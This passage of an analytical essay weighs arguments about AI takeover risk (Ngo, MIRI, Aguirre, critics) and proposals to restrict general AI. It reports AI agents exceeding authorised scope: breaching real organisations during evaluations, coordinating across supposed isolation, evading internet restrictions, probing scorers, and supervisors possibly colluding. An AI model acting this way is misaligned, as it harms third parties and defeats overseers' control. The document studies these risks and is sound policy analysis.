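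AI development since then has been closer to what Christiano hoped for than to Ngo's extreme case, because developers train models on real programming tasks and keep correcting them after release. But users will always give a general model tasks that its developers never tested. Models can also answer more questions about their own circumstances than they used to. Ngo and colleagues found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of a set of difficult questions about topics such as its design and training. They also cite evidence that more training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

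Other AI systems could help with supervision, but Ngo and colleagues worry that these might collude with the system they are supposed to check. A commenter on *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, an online version of their argument, thought the argument relied too heavily on this point. The commenter suggested a simpler difficulty, that developers would first need to know the supervising systems were trustworthy.

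### From human level to superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, expects little time for practice. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and adding processors to a computer is much easier than evolving a larger brain. AI could also speed up AI research. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene forcefully and soon.

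*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that simply automating existing human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could lead to results beyond anything people accomplish. A million copies of a competent engineer would be a formidable workforce even if none were a genius. This makes superhuman results likely soon after human-level AI, but it doesn't show how soon a single system would outthink every human.

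MIRI's historical evidence is weaker. MIRI claims that once AI can do something at all, it soon does it far better than any person. A commenter objected that this was false for chess, Go, mathematics, essays and programming. A defender of MIRI conceded that the wording was exaggerated, since chess programs took decades to become clearly better than people, and Go programs took about eight years. But the defender argued that the length of the delay depends on when one starts counting. In the defender's example, a job requires a program to recognise dogs with less than 10 per cent error, so a program with 15 per cent error can't do the job at all. Once a program's error falls below 10 per cent, it is immediately much faster and cheaper than a person.

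Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, complains that the book relies on a very rapid rise in ability but hardly argues for one. She points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from "village idiot" to Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years in between. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a rapid rise. But if progress is continuous, developers should get more than one attempt at making capable AI safe, which weakens the claim that failure is nearly certain.

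MIRI also argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be bad for people. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* accuses MIRI of a statistical fallacy. In its example, nearly all the whole numbers a computer can store in 32 bits are above a million, but this doesn't mean that a stranger probably has more than a million children. Ben Garfinkel made a similar point about cars in a comment on Ngo's report. Most possible arrangements of car parts have no working steering wheel, but this tells us little about the cars that engineers build. The risk depends on which goals training tends to produce, so the experiments on goal misgeneralisation are better evidence than a count of possible goals.

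### What a period of human-level AI would change

The strongest published objection to MIRI's account is that several years of roughly human-level AI could make the world much better prepared. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, another review of the book, accepts that building superintelligence with current methods in a world like today's could be fatal. But it argues that superintelligence may arrive after people have used powerful AI for years and have often seen it do things its developers didn't intend. The review says Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that these differences don't matter, and that they barely try. Lawfare also lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions the book leaves open.

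In the discussion of MIRI's essay, a commenter who puts the risk of AI takeover at about 35 per cent lists what people could do with those years. They could study when human-level systems become deceptive, test ways to prevent it, and use the systems for safety research and for jobs that would be too dangerous to give to a superintelligence. Such systems would also make the importance of AI obvious to the public. One participant estimates that three years of this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

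MIRI's defenders reply by comparing AI development to a city raising a baby dragon. The city may gain plenty of experience with the dragon, but eventually the dragon will be strong enough to burn the city, and the methods that worked on the baby must then work on the adult the first time. This is the generalisation problem again, because developers would have to trust that good behaviour in a system that can't take over will continue in one that can. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the chance that developers learn enough from weaker systems to stop making them more powerful.

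Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) suggests that human-level AI might help people stop building more capable AI. An AI about as capable as Elon Musk, even one that didn't share human goals, could have reason to fear a smarter successor whose goals differed from its own, and might warn its developers. Bayesian Investor is about 85 per cent confident that, before any AI can conquer the world, another will be able to convince most voters that AI is a bigger concern than nuclear weapons. He would therefore require companies to regularly ask their best models how risky the next one would be to build. The answers would be useful only if the models were honest, and their honesty is part of what the companies would be trying to determine.

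Another advantage of general systems is that people can instruct them in ordinary language. A programmer who rewards a robot for clearing a table may forget to penalise it for breaking the plates, but a language model has already learned that people don't want broken plates. This makes mistakes in specifying a task less likely. The model may still not do what people want, because it can give the right answers in an ethics test without being disposed to act on them. Collier notes that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in 2025, yet open hostility of the kind Microsoft's early Bing chatbot showed was very rare. But she agrees that the methods behind this success may not work on much more capable systems.

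There is also some evidence that general systems can help with safety research. Claude agents outperformed two human researchers on one well-defined safety problem. MIRI thinks it is unsafe to rely on possibly misaligned AI for such work. That concern is smallest when people can check the results themselves and grows as the work becomes harder to judge. A sudden leap in capabilities, like Soares's sharp left turn, would remove most of these benefits.

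### What general systems could do by 2026

The most worrying abilities that general models have shown are in computer security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

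A system that can't break through a barrier might persuade a person to open it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, reports that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study shows a broad system surpassing professionals at influencing people, but it doesn't measure whether AI can persuade an engineer to break a security rule, which could be much harder than raising a donation.

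The best experiment on novices in biology found much less benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 participants with little laboratory experience. Some could use mid-2025 language models, while the others had only the internet. The main measure was completion of a whole series of laboratory tasks. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the series, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

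Those percentages represent only four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Pooled across tasks, the results suggest that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a reduction, to 2.62. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to exist. For experts, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

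### Unauthorised actions and the pauses that followed

Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had done things nobody had authorised:

| Company | What happened | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August |
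| Anthropic, disclosed in July | Three models breached three real organisations during evaluations that began in April | Halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got around internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot | Stopped that training run, then paused most other work that let its most capable models use tools |

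METR's investigation, published in August, gives the fullest account of the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

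News reports disagree about what caused OpenAI's September pause. Press Trust of India traced it to the agent that consulted the chatbot, while AP linked it to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Meta also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, although Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

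### Misaligned goals or poor containment

Poor containment clearly contributed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could communicate although they were supposed to be isolated, and Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured. Effective isolation would have kept the outside organisations safe whatever the models were trying to do. A model told to attack test systems in a badly configured exercise might also mistake a real company for one of its targets, which would be more like an error than a bad goal.

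Containment can't explain why so many agents joined an attack that nobody had requested. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying more to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked than to steal the answers. Ngo and colleagues had similarly warned that training might teach a system to care about the mechanism that scores its work. The attack doesn't show whether the agents had a lasting goal of this kind or had devised a strategy for one test.

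An AISI experiment separates the two explanations better, because the containment worked. AISI gave an early version of Astra a cyber task in a fully simulated environment and switched off OpenAI's cyber filters. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra exceeded its instructions even though there was no accidental gap in containment. The increase between the models is harder to interpret, because the test counted only completed attacks and the older model may have tried and failed more often.

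Both explanations are right, but the published evidence of "misaligned goals" points only to agents that pursued a task or a score too far and ignored limits on how they could do it. It doesn't show a model with a long-term plan to gain power. Agents that aggressively pursued short-term tasks still breached real organisations, and developers can't count on later models to stay focused on short-term tasks.

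The incidents were also serious warnings that came before superintelligence, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded by halting valuable work, as MIRI's critics would expect. But the halts were short and covered only part of the industry, and by November people were already using GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody has shown that the lessons from this year's agents will apply to systems that can plan for years.

### Plans to stop short of full generality

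*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments allow powerful AI but prevent systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, is most worried about this combination. By autonomy he means acting with little human oversight. Full AGI, as he defines it, would match or exceed top human experts at nearly every mental task.

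These examples are a rough application of his test:

| System | High autonomy | High generality | High intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes, for proteins |
| Driverless taxi | Yes | No | Yes, for driving |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | No | Yes | Increasingly |
| Agent that works alone for days on many kinds of task | Yes | Yes | Increasingly |

Aguirre argues against generality partly because general systems are hard to predict. A chess program makes moves that its programmers can't foresee, but it only plays chess. People can't reliably predict what a general system will be able to do, how it will behave or what answers it will give. GPT-4, for example, developed many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended.

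Aguirre proposes that governments measure the computing power developers use to train and run models, and set hard limits on both. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection. He would still allow some general systems, and his preferred "Tool AI" can include a general model of about average human ability, combined with specialised systems, as long as people keep guaranteed control.

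In his essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, the German author Karl von Wendt argues that people can have most of what they hope for from general AI without building it. One reader of the essay compares general AI to stem cells, which can turn into many other kinds of cell but are especially likely to cause cancer. The reader estimates that an adult has only about 200,000 stem cells among more than 30 trillion cells, or one in every 150 million. The comparison also suggests a problem for a narrow-first path, because specialised cells develop from less specialised ones, just as AI companies make many of their narrow products by cutting down general models.

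Campaign groups have proposed comparable plans, though they would restrict different things. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) calls for a 20-year ban on superintelligence and restrictions on AI that improves other AI and on systems able to escape their environment. PauseAI wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. Bayesian Investor would restrict agents and exempt limited services of the kind Drexler describes. These plans would treat a model that has broad abilities but doesn't act on its own quite differently, so someone who supports one plan may not support the others.

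### Commercial pressure

Any of these plans would cost companies a great deal of money, because general models earn revenue from many industries at once. Customers also want agents that can finish a job without supervision, and this demand pushes companies to turn tools into agents. Competition also makes restraint harder. Anthropic's safety policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this pledge for cases in which it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

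Garfinkel doubts that economic incentives always prevail. After an Uber test car killed one person, progress on driverless cars seems to have slowed, although ordinary cars kill more than 30,000 people a year in the United States. The US Air Force was slow to adopt drones despite their obvious usefulness, partly because they would disrupt its organisation. The pauses of 2026 also support his view, since companies gave up training time without a law requiring it. But each pause lasted only weeks or months, and a ban would have to last for years while the potential profits grew.

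The scope of a ban affects how strongly companies will resist it. Collier says that Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Frontier developers use tens of thousands of chips. Critics think such a rule would wreck the economy. Bayesian Investor expects much less industry resistance to a narrower restriction on agents. He warns that any halt could move development to a black market, or lead to a faster and more careless race once the halt ended.

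### Defining generality in law

Lawmakers would also have to decide which systems count as general, but generality has no natural cut-off. A driverless car that can interpret a police officer's hand signals is more general than one that can't, but few people want to ban it. A list of forbidden abilities would soon be out of date, and a developer might not know what a model can do until after training it.

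The European Union's AI Act offers a workable definition of a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But the Act mainly requires developers to document, test and report on such models. If the classification led to a ban, companies would have much stronger reasons to dispute it or design their models to avoid it.

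Limits on computing power are easier to verify because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Computing power is a poor measure of generality, though, since a developer could use the same amount to train a broad language model or a weather model. A fixed limit also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Recently, they have become roughly three times as efficient each year. If that continues, after three years developers could stay within the limit while training a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to achieve the same effect.

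Aguirre's test avoids some of this difficulty because generality alone doesn't trigger it. But a model's autonomy isn't fixed either. A customer can add software to a question-answering chatbot that feeds its answers back as new instructions and lets it use a computer. The law would therefore have to cover how people use a model as well as how developers train it, and rules on use are hard to enforce once anyone can download the model.

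### Dangers that specialised systems keep

A ban on general systems would leave biological design tools available to hostile experts. It would also leave a government free to build a superhuman system for finding submarines or breaking into computers. Aguirre accepts that powerful tools would need careful management but thinks people can govern these risks, as they do with other dangerous technologies. His view is plausible for most tools, though it assumes better safeguards than most biological models have today.

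Systems specialised in AI research are a more serious gap. A system that was superhuman only at AI research would be narrow by most legal definitions, yet it could help its owners build what the ban was meant to prevent. Aguirre treats human-level skill at AI research as a critical threshold, but his three properties would not necessarily cover a specialised research system. ControlAI's restriction on AI that improves other AI addresses this directly, but it would also affect ordinary coding assistants, so regulators would need to decide how much help with AI research to allow.

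Proposals to avoid generality would have been easier to adopt before general models existed. A ban on general AI in 2015 would not have taken away anything people already had, but in late 2026 it would affect products that hundreds of millions of people use, including open models that companies can't recall. Governments could still limit the computing power for new models and the autonomy of the agents that companies sell, but it would be much harder to control what people do with general models they have already downloaded.
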